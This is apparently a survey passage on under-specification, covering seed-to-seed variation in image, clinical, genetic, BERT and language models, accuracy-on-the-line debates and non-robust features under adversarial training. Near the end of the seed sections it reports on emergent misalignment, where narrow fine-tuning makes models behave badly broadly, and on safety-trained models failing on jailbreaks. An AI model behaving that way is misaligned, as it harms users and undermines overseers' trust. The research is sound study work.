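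Finally, they check that the differences between copies are systematic, because equally good copies can score differently by chance on a small test. A model that is right 80% of the time will often score 76% or 84% on a random hundred images.

### Photographs

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 50 different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. One stress test, ImageNet-C, consists of artificially damaged ImageNet test pictures, and the results here are for the strongest level of damage. Another, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation between them in brackets.

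| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on pixelated ones, and copies that did well on images with one kind of damage did not reliably do better on images with another.

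The variation on ObjectNet was smaller, so D'Amour and colleagues calculated how much the 50 accuracies would vary if chance alone decided which copies got which images wrong. Chance would produce a spread as large as the real one with a probability of only 0.002. On ImageNet the probability was 0.203, so the small differences there may well be luck.

Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. At least part of that increase has causes other than hidden differences between the copies. The copies already disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet images from the 113 classes that the two datasets share. They also classified only a quarter of the ObjectNet images correctly, and two models that both misclassify an image can easily give different wrong answers.

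Most of the accuracy loss was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, while accuracy on pixelated images varied by a few points around its mean from seed to seed. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 50 copies would be only about five points above the mean. The under-specification that shows up across seeds therefore explains why some copies handle pixelated images better than others, but not why they all handle them badly.

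### Eyes, skin and kidneys

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. The copies' AUC varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 test images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference in variation was still statistically significant after allowing for this gap (p = 0.007).

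Two of the copies also differed in calibration, which is how well a model's risk scores match real frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the images it scores at 30% show the disease. The two copies had nearly identical calibration curves for each familiar camera but clearly different curves for the new one. A clinic with that camera would get different risk estimates for the same patients depending on which copy it installed.

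Žliobaitė (2026) argues in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* that such disagreement matters most when people treat a model's output as a measurement. If two thermometers based on learned models both pass validation but disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature, there is no good reason to trust either. Žliobaitė calls a measurement stable when retrained versions of the model agree about the same observations, and points out that passing tests of accuracy, calibration and robustness does not guarantee stability.

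The evidence from skin photographs is much weaker. Ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall. But when D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the images, random groups of the same size often varied just as much. Of the four skin types they tested, only type IV showed variation that looked systematic (p = 0.03), and four independent tests would produce at least one result that extreme by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

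A model of kidney injury gives clearer evidence, because the researchers could change a specific feature. Every six hours, the model uses a patient's hospital records to predict whether they will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Doctors diagnose the condition from creatinine, a substance in the blood. Most patients have it measured in a routine morning panel, but those who need closer monitoring may also be tested at other times. The time of a test therefore partly reflects the hospital's routine and how worried the staff are, and a model that relies on it may fail in a hospital with a different routine.

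D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of this model on the records of 703,782 patients, using five seeds for each of three network designs. The models scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main accuracy measure. They then shifted the time of day in the test records, and in another test also removed the blood results that doctors do not need for the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the gaps between the models widened. The changes reversed quite different numbers of decisions in two models that differed only in their seed, and the reversed decisions were mostly for different patients or at different times.

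### A thousand genetic risk scores

Under-specification can occur without a neural network or a random seed. A genetic risk score is usually a linear model that adds up the effects of many genetic variants, the places where people's DNA differs. People often inherit neighbouring variants together, so these variants carry nearly the same information and it is hard to tell which of them affects the trait. Analysts commonly group the correlated variants and keep one from each group.

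D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, mostly by picking representatives at random. All the scores did about equally well on British participants who were not in the training data. Their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between results in the two groups was only 0.135. The representatives chosen by a standard software tool gave slightly better results than the random ones for the British group, but no better results for the non-British group.

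A variant that often accompanies the causal one can do so less often in another population. The British data contain almost nothing that could distinguish the two, so a model can rely on either and reach nearly the same training loss. As in the random-feature model, equally accurate functions respond differently to the same shift, but here the shift occurs naturally and was not designed to cause harm.

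### Stereotypes in BERT

The language experiments used BERT, a 340-million-parameter model that developers pretrain on a large body of text and then fine-tune for a particular task. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it with five seeds and fine-tuned each resulting model with 20 more seeds, which gave 100 models for each task.

One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. As a stress test, the researchers had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and took the difference between the two similarity scores. They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model that does not associate professions with gender would have a correlation near zero. Across the 100 models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although their scores on the task itself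 were all between 0.87 and 0.90.

In another task, the models worked out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 when they compared different kinds of system, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the system. In both tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to the gender correlation, which suggests that a model does not need strong stereotypes to be accurate. However, even the lowest correlation was well above zero, so no seed removed the stereotype.

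Models that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble each other in this respect, especially on the pronoun task. Someone who downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it is therefore using the result of only one of many possible pretraining runs, and fine-tuning again with a new seed will not show how models from the other runs would have behaved.

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence implies another. Accuracy on a standard test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but it varied much more on most of the stress tests. These include sentence pairs that share many words without one implying the other, so counting shared words gives the wrong answer. Success on one stress test was usually a poor guide to success on the others, so a developer who picks the copy that best resists one shortcut has little reason to expect it to resist the rest.

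### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since retrained many other kinds of model, including the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026), which studies speech recognition, is the closest recent match to the original protocol. The researchers fine-tuned a speech model built on a two-billion-parameter language model six times, each with a different random seed, on recordings of people reading audiobooks. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the share of words that the copies got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, it varied by 8.57 points. The copy with the lowest error on the audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice.

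Common Voice is also harder, and error rates can vary more on harder tests. To allow for this, Ginjala and colleagues divided the standard deviation on each test by the average error. This ratio was 1.1% on easy audiobook recordings, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice, so difficulty explains part of the increase, but the change of source explains most of it. The pattern also appeared with a language model four times as large, although that experiment used only three seeds.

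The researchers also increased the number of recordings in a test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998. The margin of error for a single copy became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.273 to 1.219, because testing on more recordings makes each copy's score more precise but doesn't make the copies more alike. Training on a larger and more varied set of recordings reduced the effect of the seed, though not on every measure. The amount of training data alone does not explain this reduction, because going from 100 to 460 hours of similar audio had increased the effect of the seed.

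Retrained copies of a model may fall into distinct groups, which a standard deviation can hide. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some copies could do the longer sums and others mostly failed, with few in between. Single-layer networks always failed on the longer sums, even though they were perfect on the lengths they were trained on.

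Larger networks succeeded more often in these experiments. They also did so when Zhao and colleagues randomised the last part of a pretrained language model 80 times and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With half a billion parameters, the copies split into a group that learned to give valid answers and a group that did not, while with 1.5 billion, all of them learned. Because the questions were part of the training material, the experiment tested whether the models had learned the task, not how they behave after a shift.

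*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a public set of language models trained repeatedly from scratch, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden jumps in training loss that a developer would have noticed.

The runs agreed much less on individual answers than on averages. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, it was about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, as when guessing among four options, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

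Measured gender bias varied a lot between these runs, but van der Wal and colleagues attributed this to small or poorly made benchmarks rather than real differences between the models. The same problem may affect the BERT results, but D'Amour and colleagues found that the main pattern of disagreement among 20 copies of BERT matched familiar stereotypes at its extremes. Some copies treated "a man" and "a receptionist" as near-contradictions and others did not. Noise would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

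Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten PolyPythias runs at each size to follow the disagreement through training. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment s. For two copies with probabilities p and q, the difference at one point in a text is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log (p(s) / q(s))

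This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the copies agree exactly. Suppose that one copy gives two words 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 50% each. Using logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of copies and many points in ordinary text, and found four phases:

- **Up to about step 16:** all copies give every word nearly the same probability, and their differences barely change.
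- **Steps 16 to 256:** they learn how common each word is. The frequencies are the same for every copy, so the copies quickly become more alike.
- **Steps 256 to 2,000:** they start to use the surrounding words and quickly grow apart.
- **After step 2,000:** they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do this faster, while the smallest hardly do it and end training about as different from each other as they began.

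The loss falls throughout training, so in the third phase each copy gets better at predicting text while becoming less like the others. By the end, the copies largely agree on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They disagree about rare words more than they did before training. These results are all for text from the same source as the training data. Highly accurate classifiers have little room to disagree on ordinary inputs, but language models have much more because the next word is often hard to predict.

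These models are tiny by current standards, and the evidence from larger ones is mixed. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model gave widely varying benchmark scores, and scores still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. But in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks. Their scores on a grammar test varied more, with a spread of 1.6 points.

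The effect of the random seed on a model's score depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares language models fine-tuned with five seeds. Its reported variances correspond to a standard deviation of about 3.6 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and 0.3 points on recognising duplicate questions.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and tried several changes to the training data and method. Then they trained one version three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek benchmark of mathematics, common sense and logic. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had tested, and they dropped five conclusions they had already written down.

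That range depends heavily on one bad run, which failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three runs, anything from 2.3 to 27.7 is compatible with the data. The benchmark is also not a held-out sample of the training data, so the result does not establish that an ordinary test would have missed the difference. Other behaviour hardly changed with the seed. All three copies reasoned in Greek and at similar length.

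The practical consequence is that a comparison between two single runs can be worthless. To detect a true difference Δ between two training methods when seeds vary with a standard deviation σ, an experimenter needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs of each method, for a 90% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm. With σ = 4.4, this gives about 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for one of 3.2. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not afford that many. One difference between training methods, of 6.9 points, did hold up, because they estimated it from 15 separately trained models. The simulations in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) lead to a similar warning for medical imaging, where variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

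Safety behaviour also varies between pretraining runs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the particular requests a safety-trained model fails to refuse depend more on its pretraining run than on its pretraining data, but how often it fails depends strongly on the data.

### Looking beyond the seed

Retraining with new random seeds gives only a lower bound on the ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying other routine choices, such as the learning rate, the optimisation algorithm and the number of examples per training step, would reveal a much larger set of near-optimal models.

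The method also misses any feature that every run shares, like the simple one in Shah and colleagues' datasets. Retraining without a suspected feature can still show whether the objective required it. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the kidney model without the time information, and it was just as accurate on ordinary data.

Another option is to search deliberately for a better-behaved model, but this failed in a recent case involving emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code or giving risky financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. The fine-tuning examples do not determine how the model should answer other questions, so a model that gave reckless advice about money but behaved well otherwise might fit them equally well.

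In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under many learning-rate schedules, which control how much each training step changes the weights. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others raised and lowered it in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score.

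Zhang and colleagues concluded that they had found no strong alternatives, though there seemed to be good ones at first. On a set of 24 questions used in earlier research, the largest difference was 16 to 17 points out of 100. Choosing the largest difference favours pairs that are far apart by chance, so random error inflates it, and it shrank as the number of questions grew. It was about 4 points with 200 everyday questions and about 2 with 320 questions about harmful behaviour. Lower training loss generally went with worse behaviour.

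Zhang's result is evidence against the idea that a slightly different training run would have produced a well-behaved model, but it covers one model, one dataset and one kind of variation. Small changes to the data may matter more than the schedule. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. Two of Zhang's schedules could also have produced models that misbehave in different ways but have the same average score. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in how they misbehave.

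A well-behaved model with an equally low loss might still exist, even though the search didn't find one. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that models reach the broadly misaligned solution much more easily than a narrow one. Every schedule might share this bias towards the broad solution and therefore miss the well-behaved model.

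## Does ordinary test accuracy predict accuracy on new data? Comparisons across many models

Retrained copies of one model can perform very differently on new data. Across many different models, however, accuracy on the ordinary test often predicts accuracy on shifted data almost exactly. This pattern is the strongest challenge to the importance of under-specification. If it always held, a developer could pick the model with the best ordinary test score and expect it to do best on new data too.

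### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to deep neural networks. They plotted each model as a dot, with ordinary test accuracy (on held-out data from the training source) on the horizontal axis and accuracy on new data (from another source) on the vertical axis. The dots often fell close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on new data that the line accounts for.

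| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
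| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The models generally lost accuracy on the new data, but in the best cases their ordinary test accuracy predicted the size of the loss very closely. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line relating the two accuracies, and hardly ever off it.

Miller and colleagues rescale both axes with the probit function, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Without this rescaling, accuracies near 100% would crowd together and the straight lines would bend.

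They also offer a simple theory of why a line should appear. Suppose that the inputs of two classes scatter around the points μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1 is then right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, so the probit of its accuracy is θ·μ/σ. Now let the new data multiply μ by α, multiply σ by γ and move the class centres by a distance β in a random direction Δ. The new probit is

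(α/γ) × (θ·μ/σ) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

In d dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d in size, so the second term is close to zero when d is large. Every classifier then lies near a line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a model with 97.7% ordinary accuracy gets about 91.9% on the new data, and one with 84.1% gets about 75.8%.

The second term vanishes because the shift does not depend on the classifier. In D'Amour and colleagues' random-feature network, by contrast, an adversary chose the shift to hurt one particular model, and Miller and colleagues note that such a choice can break the linear relationship. The theory also requires the noise to vary across directions in the same way after the shift as before it. When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal size in all directions to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise varied across directions in the same way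 as the images.

### How a line can hide differences between copies

A survey can show a strong trend across models even when copies of one model differ greatly in accuracy on new data, because the survey includes models of very different quality. The following invented example has five designs and three copies of each, and all copies of a design have the same ordinary accuracy.

| Design | Ordinary accuracy | New accuracy, copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
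|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 32% | 35% | 38% |
| B | 65% | 42% | 45% | 48% |
| C | 75% | 52% | 55% | 58% |
| D | 85% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| E | 95% | 72% | 75% | 78% |

The designs' average accuracies on new data have a variance of 200, and copies of the same design vary around their average with a variance of 6. R² is therefore 200/206, or 0.97. But a developer who has settled on design E cannot use ordinary accuracy to tell the 72% copy from the 78% copy. If the five designs had scored between 93% and 97% on the ordinary test, with everything else the same, the variance between designs would be 2 and R² would fall to 0.25.

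On some shifts, though, the linear fits limit how much the seed can matter. Each dot in Miller and colleagues' plots is a single training run, so differences between seeds add to the scatter around the line. With an R² of 0.997, the typical distance from the line is √0.003, or about 5%, of the standard deviation across models. If that standard deviation were 15 points, the typical miss would be less than one point. So when the new data is a careful re-creation of a familiar dataset, under-specification can change overall accuracy only slightly.

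Ordinary accuracy is a much weaker predictor on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides in which models look for breast cancer that has spread. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation remained high after they averaged ten training runs of each model, so the model's design mattered as well as the random seed.

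### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

If a background accompanies one class in the training data and the other class in the new data, relying on it raises ordinary accuracy and lowers accuracy on the new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in real data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks that other researchers had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds, using ten new seeds for each network and between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly all of the ten networks, the retrained versions with higher ordinary accuracy did worse at the new hospital.

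The range of ordinary test accuracy was narrow, so further classifiers were trained with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Across the wider range these covered, accuracy on new data first rose with ordinary test accuracy, then fell as ordinary test accuracy kept rising.

Earlier surveys could easily have missed this decline. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained normally for ten passes and put all ten groups on one plot. The plot then showed a vertical line of models with similar ordinary test accuracy but very different accuracy on new data, which is how under-specification appears. A falling line suggests structural conflict, so the same experiment could support either diagnosis, depending on which models the researchers kept.

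Teney and colleagues found that higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy on new data, to differing extents, on four of five other datasets, including the pictures of water birds and land birds. They also prove that in a simple linear model, adding a spurious feature can lower the ordinary loss while raising the loss on new data. They don't know how common the pattern is. The trade-off can sometimes be avoided. In their Camelyon17 experiment, methods that build in extra knowledge of the task beat both the best ordinary accuracy and the best accuracy on new data.

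### Subsets on which better models do worse

Average accuracy over all the new data can hide a part of it on which models with higher ordinary test accuracy do worse. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) reports work from Marzyeh Ghassemi's group at MIT. Ghassemi said that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

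For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, selects a subset of the new examples by giving each one a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights to minimize the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the subset, with a penalty that keeps the subset near a chosen size. They used 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to choose between versions of it and 20% to test it.

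For each dataset, the table shows the largest listed subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the dots follow a straight line, and the rank correlation uses only their order.

| New data | Examples | Largest subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
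| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

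Salaudeen and colleagues round the X-ray share to 75%, the upper figure in Ghassemi's remark. One of their plots gives a correlation of −0.60 for that subset instead of −0.46. The correlation is more strongly negative, at −0.83, for a slightly smaller subset of 50,000 X-rays (70% of the total).

These numbers support a weaker claim than Ghassemi's. A negative correlation means that models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse on the subset, but the best model overall need not be the worst there. The correlation also doesn't measure how much worse they do. Suppose that model A correctly classifies 560 of 700 selected images and 150 of the other 300, while model B correctly classifies 539 of the 700 and 240 of the 300. B is more accurate overall, by 77.9% to 71.0%, but less accurate on the selected images, by 77% to 80%. The sketches, which supply the 6%, and hospital 5 also have positive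 rank correlations, so a few unusual models may be responsible for the negative correlations.

The search alone does not explain the subsets, because the correlations come from models that played no part in the selection. On the X-rays, the effect survived even when the test models belonged to different architecture families. Random subsets generally kept the positive correlation. Mislabelled examples could produce some of the pattern, because an accurate model contradicts a wrong label more often than a poor one does. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the examples models most often get wrong usually show almost no correlation. That check is weak where nearly every model fails, because accuracy then hardly varies. The 7,500 hardest X-rays also had a correlation of −0.44. But wrong labels could hardly account for most of the X-rays.

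### Choosing a model by its average

Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the highest ordinary accuracy only if the expected shifts are of a kind that produces a linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on new data. They advise against working on ordinary accuracy alone. Teney and colleagues object that the method used in many studies guarantees the conclusion. If researchers discard every model with less than the best ordinary accuracy, they cannot find out whether a discarded model did better on new data.

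The dispute is partly about what a developer wants. Choosing a chest X-ray model by ordinary accuracy would still tend to give good average performance at the new hospital. But Salaudeen and colleagues found that the models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity.

A model that relies more on a shortcut can still have the higher average accuracy on new data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares two ways of training text classifiers when a cue about actors correlates with the label. Ordinary training scored 0.870 where the cue still helped, 0.759 where it was absent and 0.574 where it misled. A method meant to discourage shortcuts scored 0.726, 0.716 and 0.671. With the three conditions weighted equally, ordinary training has the higher average, 0.734 against 0.704,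 although its accuracy depends far more on the cue.

### Larger language and vision models

For models trained on much of the web, it is hard to say which data are new. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that the training data may already cover the domains that a test is supposed to introduce. Salaudeen and colleagues faced this problem when they tested vision-language models, which process images and text, on their difficult subsets without further training. The correlations were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00, but the researchers decline to call this robustness because the models may have been trained on both datasets or neither.

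In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of up to 32 billion parameters to judge whether one sentence implies another, then tested them on seven other datasets. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on one of these and 49.7%, about chance, on another. At many points during fine-tuning, they also calculated how far accuracy on each new dataset was above or below what ordinary test accuracy predicted. Doing better than predicted on one dataset sometimes went with doing better on another and sometimes with doing worse, and the direction could differ between models even for the same two datasets. Accuracy on a single new dataset is therefore poor evidence of robustness in general.

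Studies disagree on whether larger models are more robust. *ThinkBench* (2025) reports that larger language models were more accurate and more robust on altered reasoning problems. But *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tested 11 vision-language models under 133 kinds and strengths of image damage, found that robustness did not follow parameter count.

Other recent tests find differences between models that ordinary accuracy does not show. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026), pairs of models within one percentage point of each other on accuracy differed by 4–7% in how much accuracy they lost on new data. In every pair, the model whose reasoning steps were better grounded in the images lost less. The study covered only eight models and three benchmarks, so this result is suggestive at most. *DeconDTN-Toolkit*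 (2026) measured accuracy on the worst-off group when the mix of data sources changed. Across five seeds, worst-group accuracy on ordinary data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy on new data.

Difficulty alone does not seem to explain the losses of vision-language models. In *OODBench* (2026), losses on different samples of hard but familiar images correlated with one another at above 0.9, but losses on out-of-distribution images correlated with those on hard images at −0.65.

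### What the plots leave out

The plots show how accurate models are, but not which features they use. If cows stand on grass in both the training photographs and the new ones, a classifier that recognises grass and one that recognises cows can appear at the same point on the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that this problem is general, and that lines appear because the usual test sets do not change the harmful correlations. OODSelect finds examples on which models with higher ordinary test accuracy do worse, but it doesn't identify the responsible features either. When Salaudeen and colleagues asked language and vision models to describe what set the selected photographs apart, the answers were inconsistent.

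Surveying more models does not necessarily cover more of the near-optimal set. Most surveyed models come from similar training algorithms, and Teney and colleagues point out that even convolutional networks and vision transformers fail in similar ways. A survey of Shah and colleagues' networks would have shown a regular pattern, because they all relied on the simplest feature. On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues reached classifiers outside the usual range without changing the architecture, by adding a penalty for relying on the same features as each other.

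## Image classifiers trained on signals people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues directly tested which features a classifier can learn from. They altered training images so that only certain features could predict the label, trained a new network on them, and tested it on ordinary photographs. The network can do well only if those features also predict the labels of ordinary photographs. In the strictest version, every training image looks mislabelled to a person, yet the network still learns to recognise a large share of ordinary photographs.

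### Useful features that a small change can reverse

In a task with two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1. A feature f turns an input x into a number, and Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is ρ-useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data distribution. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature's sign matches the label, so a useful feature points to the right class on average. Robustness involves an adversary who may add any change δ from a permitted set Δ(x), such as all changes below a certain size. A feature is γ-robustly useful if

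E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A robust feature still points to the right class on average after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ well above zero but fails the robustness condition for every γ ≥ 0.

A feature can be both useful and fragile if it adds up many weak signals. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced an example of this kind, adapted here with invented numbers. An image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Each value is 0.02 × y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where y is the image's label, either +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only one value is right 50.8% of the time. Averaging all 3,072 values keeps the signal at 0.02 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3072,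 or about 0.018. The signal is then 1.11 times that standard deviation, so the average classifies about 87% of images correctly.

If an adversary shifts every value by 0.04 against the label, the signal in the average moves from 0.02 to −0.02 and accuracy drops to about 13%, even though the shift is only 1/25 of the noise in a single value. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a general formula for linear features, in which usefulness under attack equals ordinary usefulness minus the size of the attack times the feature's sensitivity to it. In this example, that is 0.74 − 0.04 × 37, or about −0.74, so the attack exactly reverses the feature.

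Suppose the image also contains a shape people can see. A shape detector outputs +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. A shift of 0.04 is far too small to flip its output. The table compares three classifiers.

| Classifier | Ordinary images | Every value shifted by 0.04 against the label |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 3,072 values | 87% | 13% |
| Shape alone | 90% | 90% |
| Most accurate combination for ordinary images | 94% | 41% |

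In this example, ordinary training favours combining the shape detector with the faint signal, which people cannot see, because the signal corrects some of the detector's mistakes.

### How adversarial training changes the objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on unaltered inputs small. Adversarial training replaces this with

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

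where L is the loss of the network with parameters θ. The algorithm handles the inner maximum first. For each training image, it calculates which small changes to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction and repeats. If the image moves too far from the original, the algorithm pulls it back to the permitted distance. This procedure is projected gradient descent, and Ilyas and colleagues used seven steps of it. The algorithm then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered image, and the cycle starts again with the next batch.

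Changes to the small photographs of CIFAR-10 could have a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, alters each by about 0.009, or about two of the 256 brightness levels in a normal image file.

In the shape example, the shape alone scores better on the new objective than the combination does, because under attack it is 90% accurate and the combination is 41% accurate. Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two classes that each form a bell-shaped cloud of points. As the attacks used in training get stronger, the classifier becomes less sensitive to directions in which a small change has a large effect, even if those directions are useful for ordinary classification.

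### Rebuilding images from a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues next asked whether the data alone could make a network robust. They first trained a network adversarially and treated the numbers in its last layer before the output as the features it uses. For each training photograph, they picked a starting photograph at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 steps so that it produced nearly the same numbers in that layer. They then gave the changed image the training photograph's label. Because the starting photograph was chosen at random, any remaining trace of it should not help a network learn the label.

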